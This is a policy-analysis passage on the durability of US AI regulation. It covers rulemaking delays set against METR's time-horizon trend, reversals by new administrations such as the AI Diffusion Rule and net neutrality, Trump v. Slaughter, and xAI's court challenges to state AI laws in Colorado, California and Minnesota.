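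These periods are long compared with the pace of AI progress. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly a hundredfold in two years. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR put it at about an hour in March 2025 and now finds up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks.

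| Process | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median major rule (Cato Institute) | 13 months | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Average D.C. Circuit challenge (Livingston) | 13 months | 3.5 | 12 times |
| The rule followed by the challenge | 26 months | 7.2 | 145 times |
| The noncompete ban, proposal to end of appeal | 32 months | 8.9 | 470 times |

The last column is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow down or speed up. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and a model that can work a hundred times longer is not necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. But a hundredfold increase would raise today's 27 hours to 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. If an agency proposed a safety test based on what models can do in a day, the test would probably be obsolete before it became binding.

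Other duties, such as reporting serious incidents or protecting model weights, would go out of date more slowly because they make sense whatever a model can do. Legislatures are not necessarily better than agencies at keeping technical details current. The 10^26-operation threshold from President Biden's 2023 order is still in the state laws of 2025 and 2026. Delegation lets an agency change such a number without waiting for a legislative vote, but this helps only if the agency can make the change within months.

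### Skipping the ordinary procedure

Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want Congress to remove most of the procedural delay. Both organizations are concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Mark and Scher favor requiring government approval before developers release frontier models, and they agree that only a new statute could authorize this. But they expect an ordinary agency to be too slow to run the system, so they would have Congress exempt AI licensing from notice and comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes agencies get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

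White House review can take up to 90 days before a rule is proposed and another 90 before it is final. Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days, though complex rules may need 180. Mark and Scher list paperwork steps that take 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 more. An agency might have to repeat these steps each time it changed what it asked developers to report. The steps would apply even though there are few frontier developers, because the government treats any generally applicable rule as covering at least ten people or companies.

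The exemption would probably save less time than these maximums suggest. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, puts a typical White House review at about two and a half months. Two reviews and a 60-day comment period would therefore take around seven months, plus the time needed to answer the comments. Agencies can usually combine much of the paperwork process with the proposal. Saving seven months would be worthwhile, since that is almost two doublings. But the agency would still have to gather good evidence, which is the slowest work, because a court could strike down a rule that lacked it. Mark and Scher accept that an agency would need to do considerable research before starting the formal process.

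An exemption from notice and comment, granted by Congress, would be much safer than a claim of good cause because the agency would not have to prove an emergency. Challengers also could not argue, as they often do, that the agency ignored an important comment. But the agency would lose much of the record it uses to defend itself. Officials learn from comments what a rule would do in practice, and their published answers show a judge that they considered the objections. Without comments, developers would raise their best technical points for the first time in court, when it would be too late for the agency to add its answers to the rule.

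Comments are probably valuable here because the companies know more about frontier models than the government does. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions and found that only 32 percent of the original obligations survived in recognizable form. Comments may not have caused the changes, and agencies may have kept some duties in different words, but the finding suggests that a first draft is often a poor guide to what an agency will want after more thought. Under Mark and Scher's plan, a first draft could immediately determine whether a company may release its product.

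A faster process would also help officials who want to weaken the rules. Without the comment requirement, a new administration could cancel a licensing rule almost immediately. Losing White House review would matter less, because a President who disliked a rule could still tell the agency not to issue it.

The case for an exemption from advance public comment is strongest for updates, such as adding a test after a new model shows an unexpected ability, and weakest for the rule that creates the licensing system. Congress could require comments on the original rule and let the agency make later technical changes through interim final rules. Each change could expire after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a final version. Without that deadline, the agency would have little reason to do either.

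## What survives a change of government

A new government can undo an AI rule that has held up in court. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI within hours of returning to office, and four months later the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the most ambitious AI regulation it had issued under Biden. Other measures take longer to undo, but a government can also leave a law in place and ignore it.

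### How a new government undoes a measure

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing another, without holding a comment period or giving reasons. Unfinished rules are almost as vulnerable. New presidents now usually freeze pending rules on their first day, and agencies then withdraw or stop working on the ones they dislike, as Commerce did with its 2024 proposal to require reports from frontier AI developers.

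To repeal a final rule, an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again and defend the repeal in court. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) explains that courts require the agency to give "good reasons" for the change. If the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier findings of fact, or disrupts the plans of people who relied on the old rule, the agency needs a more detailed justification than it would for a new policy. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

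Suppose Commerce had issued a testing rule after finding that models above a certain size could help someone make a pathogen. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to repeal the rule would have to address that finding, perhaps with evidence that developers' safeguards had improved. Agencies often do this badly. The first Trump administration, for example, lost nearly all the deregulation cases Brookings counted.

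The statute may also rule out a reversal. Under President George W. Bush, the EPA abandoned its earlier view that it could regulate greenhouse gases, and added that it would not do so even if it could. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that the Clean Air Act gave the agency that power, and that the agency could not refuse to use it for reasons unrelated to the statute's criteria.

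A new government can avoid all this work if a court has already ruled against the rule. The Federal Trade Commission's new leaders ended the noncompete ban by dropping the appeal, which took one commission vote and no comment period.

Congress can cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send each new rule to both chambers, which then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to pass a resolution of disapproval under special procedures. The Senate needs only a simple majority. The act is of little use against a sitting President's own rules, because the President can veto the resolution and Congress would then have to override the veto. It matters more after a new President takes office, because a rule issued near the end of one session of Congress gets a fresh review period in the next. The new Congress and President can therefore cancel rules issued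 from about the last summer of the previous presidency onward. The Congress elected in 2016 overturned 16 rules this way.

Unlike an ordinary repeal, cancellation under the Congressional Review Act also bars the agency from issuing another rule in "substantially the same form", according to the law firm Pillsbury. In 2001 Congress canceled a Clinton administration rule on repetitive strain injuries at work, and the Labor Department has not issued a general standard on the subject since. The Securities and Exchange Commission did replace a canceled rule on payments by oil and mining companies to governments, but with a much weaker version. If an administration finished an AI testing rule in its last months and Congress canceled it, a later administration that wanted the rule back might need a new statute.

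Repealing a statute requires passage by both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the President's signature. Defunding a statute is much easier. Congress has given the Office of Technology Assessment no money since 1995, although the law that created it is still in force. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Congress would have to appropriate it each year. A hostile majority could leave the center without staff to license auditors by not appropriating the money.

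### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule shows how little it may take for a new administration to undo a rule. Commerce issued it under ECRA, its export control statute, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for companies in close allied countries. Many other countries received quotas, measured in total computing power, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* promised a running public count of the quota each country had used. The rule also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. These covered only the most advanced models whose developers kept the weights private.

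| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule takes effect, but companies get until May 15 to comply, and until January 2026 with some provisions |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces in a press release that it will not enforce the rule |
| February 26, 2026 | Commerce sends the White House a draft replacement |
| March 13, 2026 | Commerce withdraws the draft |
| May 12, 2026 | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) finds that Commerce should have sent its non-enforcement policy to Congress |
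| November 19, 2026 | Commerce formally rescinds the rule |

The compliance delay was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it also moved the start of the main duties to four months after the inauguration, so the new administration could drop the rule before anyone had to obey it.

In May 2025, Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its staff not to enforce it. But Commerce did not repeal the rule, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Two versions of the press release differed on whether Commerce had "announced" a rescission or "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the Congressional Review Act applied.

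In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted Commerce's argument that its planned rescission of the Diffusion Rule was unfinished and so not yet open to review. But GAO treated the decision not to enforce the rule as itself a new rule, because it was final, applied to every company, and suspended licensing duties that the Diffusion Rule had created. GAO contrasted this with a year of leniency that the Education Department once gave student borrowers, during which payments remained due and interest kept building up. Commerce had also hurt its case by telling GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

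Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026), but it had little practical effect. GAO cannot make an agency comply, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing most disputes under it. Congress could have voted to disapprove the non-enforcement policy, but Trump would surely have vetoed the resolution.

Exporters were left with a legally binding rule that the government had said in a press release it would not enforce. "Either fix it or don't," said Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, in Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She advised exporters to comply with the rule as published. A year later, the law firm Pillsbury still advised clients to check transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export law. A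 company that relied on the press release would have a good defense, but probably not a certain one.

The first attempt to replace the Diffusion Rule spent 15 days at the White House before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official later described it as an early draft, and Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that it would have tied chip exports to investment by foreign companies. BIS finally ended the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the old rule "has never been enforced". The new rule removed the controls on model weights and the worldwide license requirement for chips, and added a license requirement for supplying chips to data centers that rent large amounts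 of computing power to Chinese companies.

Commerce kept some of Biden's rule, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on certain foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Both administrations wanted to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military, so the provisions that served this aim were easier to retain than the quotas for friendly countries.

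Under ECRA, neither Biden's officials nor Trump's had to wait for public comments, so the rule was easy both to issue and to abandon. ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review protects Commerce from developers who challenge a control, and also from anyone who sues to have one enforced. Rules for frontier models issued under ECRA would therefore be hard to challenge in court, but a president of the other party could easily drop them.

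### Net neutrality

Even when an agency follows the full procedure each time, a rule can change with every President. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites, or charging them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can impose these rules if broadband is a "telecommunications service", like a telephone line, but not if it is an "information service". Congress defined both terms in 1996 but did not clearly put broadband under either.

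The FCC adopted net neutrality under President Obama in 2015, repealed it under Trump in 2017 and readopted it under Biden in 2024, as the Washington Examiner recounts. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the agency under *Chevron* and upheld both the 2015 classification and the opposite one that replaced it. Richard Pierce, a law professor whom Bressman and Stack discuss, had defended *Chevron* for years but changed his mind partly because of this case. He argued that companies invest less when they expect the rules to change after the next election.

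*Loper Bright* ended the cycle. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) describes how the Sixth Circuit paused the 2024 order ten days before most of it was due to take effect, then suspended it on August 1, 2024, reasoning that net neutrality was probably a major question. On January 2, 2025, three judges unanimously struck down the order in *In re MCP No. 185*, relying on the court's own reading of the statute, under which internet providers offer only an information service.

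Advocates of the FCC's net neutrality rules decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. The Sixth Circuit had contradicted two other appeals courts, which usually makes the Supreme Court more willing to hear a case, but Free Press, one of the groups, feared that an appeal would lead to a worse outcome. By then the FCC had already removed the rules from its books without notice or comment. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) quotes a lawyer on the losing side who still expects to raise the issue in a future case. State net neutrality laws such as California's remain in place, according to Perkins Coie.

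Under *Chevron*, a new administration could change what a statute allowed by reinterpreting it. Now courts decide the best reading, and later administrations must follow it. If an agency persuaded a court that an old statute covered frontier models, future administrations would probably have to accept that the agency had that power, though they could use it differently. If the agency lost, a later President who favored regulation could not simply have it claim that power again under the same statute.

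When Congress expressly delegates a decision to an agency, each new administration can pick another point within the range that Congress allowed, provided that it explains why. A statute that lets Commerce set the "minimum quality" of safety documents would help a strict standard survive in court, but it would also help a lax replacement adopted after the next election.

### How often agencies reverse themselves

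People who think agencies change their minds too easily often cite net neutrality. In *Loper Bright*, the majority complained that *Chevron* left the public in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". Bressman and Stack examined how often agencies changed their readings of statutes. They found 96 decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit had called a statute ambiguous and upheld an agency's reading of it in a notice-and-comment rule. The agency was then free to adopt a different reading, and the period covered four administrations. The agency adopted a wholly inconsistent reading in only three cases.

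The first was net neutrality. In the second, the Labor Department under Obama reversed a Bush-era rule that required certain bodies made up of public sector unions to file financial reports. The third concerned a test of whether graduates of career programs, mostly at for-profit colleges, earned enough to repay their student loans. The Education Department wrote the test under Obama, rescinded it in Trump's first term and reinstated it under Biden.

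Agencies amended most of the other rules, but in small ways, such as moving a date or clarifying a term. An earlier study by Wagner, West, McGarity and Peters traced about 180 rules through 462 later revisions and found that agencies made two-thirds of the revisions through procedures meant for minor corrections. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* gives Bressman and Stack's explanation for this stability: rulemaking takes substantial resources, so an agency that has won in court has little reason to start again unless the rule stops working.

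The study's findings are good evidence that an ordinary rule tends to last once a court has upheld it, but weaker evidence about an AI rule, mostly because of the study's design. It leaves out rules that courts struck down and rules that nobody challenged, and it counts only changes in what an agency thinks its statute means. The Fish and Wildlife Service put the gray wolf on the endangered list, removed it in some states, then more widely, and later restored it, and none of this counts as a reversal. Similarly, the Commerce Department could exempt nearly every model from testing by raising the threshold from 10^26 to 10^28 operations, without changing its reading of the law.

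The three reversals in the study all followed a change of party in the White House, on questions that divided the parties. AI does not yet divide them as clearly. The Great American AI Act draft came from one member of each party, and the Trump administration, which revoked Biden's order, has since moved to restrict models itself. A duty to report dangerous incidents might last because, as with most rules, nobody cares enough to spend two years repealing it. A licensing system would probably attract more determined opponents.

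### The TikTok statute

A statute that both parties support can still go unenforced. The 2024 TikTok law made it illegal to distribute or host the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. App stores that broke the law faced fines of $5,000 per user, in theory up to $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline.

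Three days later, Trump took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. He then repeatedly extended the pause. The law allowed the President a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced, which it wasn't. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law by carrying TikTok, and that her department was giving up any claims against them.

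This non-enforcement was hard to challenge in court. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has presumed that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A plaintiff must also show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the government has only declined to act against someone else.

In January 2026 ByteDance handed TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent, the most the law allowed. The statute therefore had some effect, though a year late and on terms the President accepted. Trump could suspend enforcement but not repeal the law, and a later administration might not honor Bondi's letters. That risk probably gave the companies and their business partners a reason to want a sale even without enforcement.

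An AI statute would also keep some of its force without enforcement. If the Great American AI Act draft became law and an administration declined to enforce it, most large developers would probably keep publishing safety frameworks, since doing so costs little and the next government could sue them. They would have more reason to ignore an expensive duty, such as delaying a profitable model. A license requirement would be especially vulnerable, because an official who opposed it could approve every application without anyone breaking the law.

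### Independent regulators after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress usually protected a regulator from elections by putting it under a commission whose members the President could not fire at will. The Blumenthal and Hawley framework called for an independent body for AI too. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The FTC has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Since 1914, the law had allowed the President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit the Supreme Court upheld in 1935. In March 2025 Trump removed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 precedent.

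The justices overruled it by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarizes the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove anyone who leads an agency that uses that power. On this view, an agency does this when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them for the government. The three dissenters argued that the decision upset more than a century of practice, and predicted chaos.

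The decision concerns only the FTC, but dozens of commissions have similar protections, and those protections are all now in doubt. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of what the majority called its unique historical status. That exception is unlikely to help a newly created AI regulator.

An AI commission that licensed models or fined developers would clearly exercise executive power, so a new President could replace its members on his first day. In *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy at such agencies to swing more from one administration to the next. In *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), DLA Piper writes that removals could also leave a commission with too few members to act. The National Labor Relations Board,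 for example, could not decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of its members.

Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before a commission can act, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to change a rule, the three members from the President's party could not repeal it alone. But the President could fire the other two, so the requirement would work only if the Senate refused to confirm replacements who agreed with him. With two seats empty, the commission could neither repeal nor update the rule, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes so quickly.

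A second possibility is to separate testing from rulemaking and enforcement. The majority left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, and it did not decide whether the President can remove the heads of agencies in the legislative branch. An institute that tested frontier models and published the results, without issuing rules or penalties, might therefore keep its independence. A later President could ignore its findings, but would have to do so publicly. Giving the institute power to demand models from unwilling developers would put its independence at risk, because it would then be enforcing a duty against private companies.

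*Slaughter* also weakens one argument for delegation. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that the President would control them. He also noted that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take those powers back. Legislators who now delegate AI policy to a commission should assume that every future President will control that policy.

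### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act, a statute, has already proved easier to change than its supporters expected. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it in 2024. The Act scheduled duties for general-purpose models to begin in August 2025, and most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to begin in August 2026. Voters elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and a new European Commission took office that December.

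In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on those dates in May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to start. The plan left in place the main duties for general-purpose models, which already applied. Writing a date into the act did not protect it once the details delegated to standards bodies ran late. But changing the date took a proposal and the agreement of two institutions, whereas the American administration suspended the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release. Colorado's legislature has also rewritten its AI law.

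The EU AI Act fixes some duties in the law itself and delegates other decisions to the Commission. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but lets the Commission change that threshold by a faster procedure than amending the act. A new Commission could therefore loosen the threshold, but it would have to do so publicly, and either the Parliament or the Council could veto the change.

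China relied on agencies for its generative AI rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services offered to the public. In July it and six other agencies issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15. The agencies softened the text after receiving comments. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective steps to improve its quality.

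Chinese courts do not strike down rules like these, because the Administrative Litigation Law bars suits against regulations and other generally binding rules. A company can contest a particular penalty but cannot ask a judge to cancel the measures. The State Council, China's cabinet, can alter or annul them. The measures have lasted because the same party stays in power and still wants them, and their legal form would not stop the agencies from replacing them in another four months.

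## How enacted AI laws fare in court

A law passed by a legislature is not open to the administrative challenges that defeat many agency rules, but it can still be challenged on several constitutional grounds. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought such challenges against laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota. Trial judges refused to block the California and Minnesota laws. Colorado replaced its law five weeks after xAI sued, before any judge had considered the merits of the case.

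### Grounds that reach a statute

The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech or force people to speak. Equal protection limits laws that treat people differently because of race, sex or similar traits. Due process requires a law to be clear enough that people can tell what it forbids and officials cannot enforce it arbitrarily. These limits bind Congress, the states and federal agencies.

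State laws can be challenged on two further grounds. Courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce that a state may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or, in some cases, burden them too heavily. This rule is called the dormant commerce clause. Federal law also overrides state laws that conflict with it.

| Ground of challenge in federal court | State law | Act of Congress | Federal agency rule |
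|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech, equal protection, vagueness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burden on interstate commerce | Yes | No | No |
| Preemption by federal law | Yes | No | No |
| Excessive delegation by Congress | No | Yes | Yes, through its statute |
| No authority, skipped procedure, bad reasoning | No | No | Yes |

A loss in court on constitutional grounds is harder to fix than one on administrative-law grounds, because neither Congress nor an agency can overrule a court's reading of the First Amendment.

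### The Colorado case

Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, health care and similar matters. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in outcomes between groups. The law exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

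xAI sued on April 9, and the National Law Review sets out its arguments. The company claimed that it would have to retrain Grok, its chatbot, or add guardrails so that the answers matched Colorado's idea of fairness. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, it relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression. That comparison suits Grok's answers to political questions better than it suits a system that ranks job applicants, and the law was about the latter.

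xAI also objected that the law applied wherever a system affected a single Colorado resident, that terms such as "reasonable care" were too vague, and that the diversity exemption wrote racial preferences into law. The vagueness claim looks weak for "reasonable care", which judges have applied in accident cases for well over a century. It is stronger for newer terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system".

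The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, and the judge allowed it the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the government join an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important, and the department's complaint raised only equal protection. The department argued that a company liable for statistical disparities would adjust its system by race or sex to remove them, so the state was in effect compelling discrimination. It also challenged the diversity exemption. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) accused Colorado of forcing companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

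The argument about disparities could apply far beyond AI, since federal law has long held employers liable for unjustified disparities in hiring. The argument has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which don't mention race or sex.

No judge ruled on any of this. The parties asked for a pause on the day the government joined, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, Colorado's attorney general may not begin enforcement or an investigation over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI had yet to request. The order also covers any replacement law enacted in that legislative session. It protects every company, although xAI had asked for an injunction covering only itself.

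Chung ordered the pause because nobody opposed it and it would save everyone money. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, counted the order as the first win for the Justice Department's AI task force. That is generous, because Colorado had agreed to the order and all sides knew that the legislature might soon rewrite the law.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the duty of care, risk management programs and yearly impact assessments among the requirements that were removed. From January 1, 2027, companies must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a person with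 authority to reverse the decision.

The lawsuit helped change the law without a judgment, but it was not the only cause. Polis had wanted revisions since he signed the original. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that in March, before xAI sued, he published a framework that dropped the bias audits. The state's chamber of commerce backed the rewrite, and both houses passed it by large majorities. The suit probably strengthened the rewrite's supporters, who were already winning, because keeping the old law now meant fighting xAI and the federal government in court. A state whose governor and legislature still wanted their law might well have defended it.

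The rewrite did not end the case either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite removed many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. But xAI may still challenge the new law, and lawyers disagree about the deadline for doing so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) counted 28 days from the governor's signature, which gave June 11. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) counts from the adoption of the state's final regulations, in late November, which would give xAI until some time in December. The order's reference to the "final adoption of rulemaking" better supports the later date. As of November 16, the docket listed no injunction motion.

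If xAI files, Colorado's law will take effect on January 1, but the state cannot punish violations until two weeks after a ruling. If xAI never files, the order has no end date, and the attorney general would probably have to ask the judge to lift it. Companies have therefore obtained something close to a stay of the law without showing that any of it is unlawful.

The regulations also matter to the merits. The new act lets the attorney general define what it means to "materially influence" a decision, and a clear definition would weaken a vagueness claim. A legislature can thus delegate the task of clarifying vague wording to an agency, but in Colorado this made the court timetable depend on how fast the agency worked.

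### Laws that require disclosure

xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 matters more for frontier models, because most enacted frontier duties are duties to disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to post a general summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, days before the law took effect. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it on March 4, 2026, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

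*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests a court might apply. Strict scrutiny is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say, and few laws survive it. Courts are more lenient with laws that regulate commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Under *Zauderer*, a required statement only has to be factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most disclosure laws pass.

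Bernal treated AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare models. He chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* mainly to misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. California won at this stage, but under a stricter test than courts have usually applied to factual disclosures.

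The Ninth Circuit has blocked some similar laws. In 2024 it stopped California from requiring social media companies to report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because companies had to "opine on" those risks. But it upheld a city's required warning about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

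California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both frontier AI laws, fall somewhere between these cases. They make developers describe how they assess catastrophic risk, which calls for opinion, as the child safety reports did. But each developer writes its own framework about its own product, and whether a model can help with a weapon is a technical question, though a disputed one. The Ninth Circuit has struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk, so a developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is controversial too. California would probably defend the requirement to publish and follow a framework more easily than any requirement to adopt the state's view of the danger.

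As of early December 2026, no company appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The lack of lawsuits over SB 53 is consistent with the view that developers were already doing most of what it requires. It is weaker evidence about the RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, because companies often sue just before a law takes effect.

A broad ruling on AB 2013 could reach both laws anyway. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that filed a brief supporting California. He expected the courts to lean toward the state, but worried more that a tougher test would let companies pause one law after another while models improved. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, which argues that the public needs this information to make decisions as consumers and citizens.

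Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie those facts to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. This advice is sound for training data but harder to follow in a safety law, where a company's judgment about whether its precautions are adequate is often the most useful thing it could publish.

Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, almost three months after the ban became law and five days before it took effect. The Justice Department supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the court refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited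 so long and had shown no irreparable harm. The court did not consider whether the ban violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed.

### Overriding state laws without Congress

The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Attorney General to form a litigation task force against these laws, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state standards. The order itself preempts nothing, according to Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), because a President generally cannot cancel state law by decree. A leaked draft criticized both SB 53 and Colorado's law, but the signed version criticized only Colorado's.

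Bullock expects the order to have the most effect through its threat to withhold federal money. States whose laws the Commerce Department lists could lose broadband grants from a pool of more than $21 billion. Small, rural, conservative states need that money more than California or New York does, so the threat is weakest against the states that have done the most to regulate frontier AI.

The order proposed two main legal theories for the task force, and Bullock doubts both. The commerce clause theory relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had required growers to pack cantaloupes inside the state, mainly to protect their reputation, and the Supreme Court contrasted this with safety laws, where it gives states more room. In *National Pork Producers Council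 v. Ross* (2023), the Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Justice Gorsuch wrote that weighing costs and benefits of this kind usually belongs to voters and their representatives. A company using this theory against New York's RAISE Act would have to persuade a judge that legislators were wrong about the act's safety benefits, which is a policy argument.

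The other theory is that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. There are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with, and Bullock adds that a company facing a plausibly preempted law could sue without the government's help.

The task force used neither theory in Colorado. In October 2026 the Justice Department merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The original group's only job was to challenge state laws, but the new one also coordinates criminal cases against people who misuse AI.

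Other agencies moved slowly. In June the Washington Legal Foundation complained that Commerce's list was late, which delayed the FCC, whose deadline ran from the list's release. On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the proposed statement's central claim, that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then, Colorado had repealed the law that the proposal singled out, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

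EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The administration's theory is that the FTC Act itself preempts state law and the commission only identifies the conflict. On this view, the act's ban on deceptive practices overrides Colorado's law, which according to the 2025 order might make models produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. If a state actually required a company to deceive its customers, federal law would prevail.

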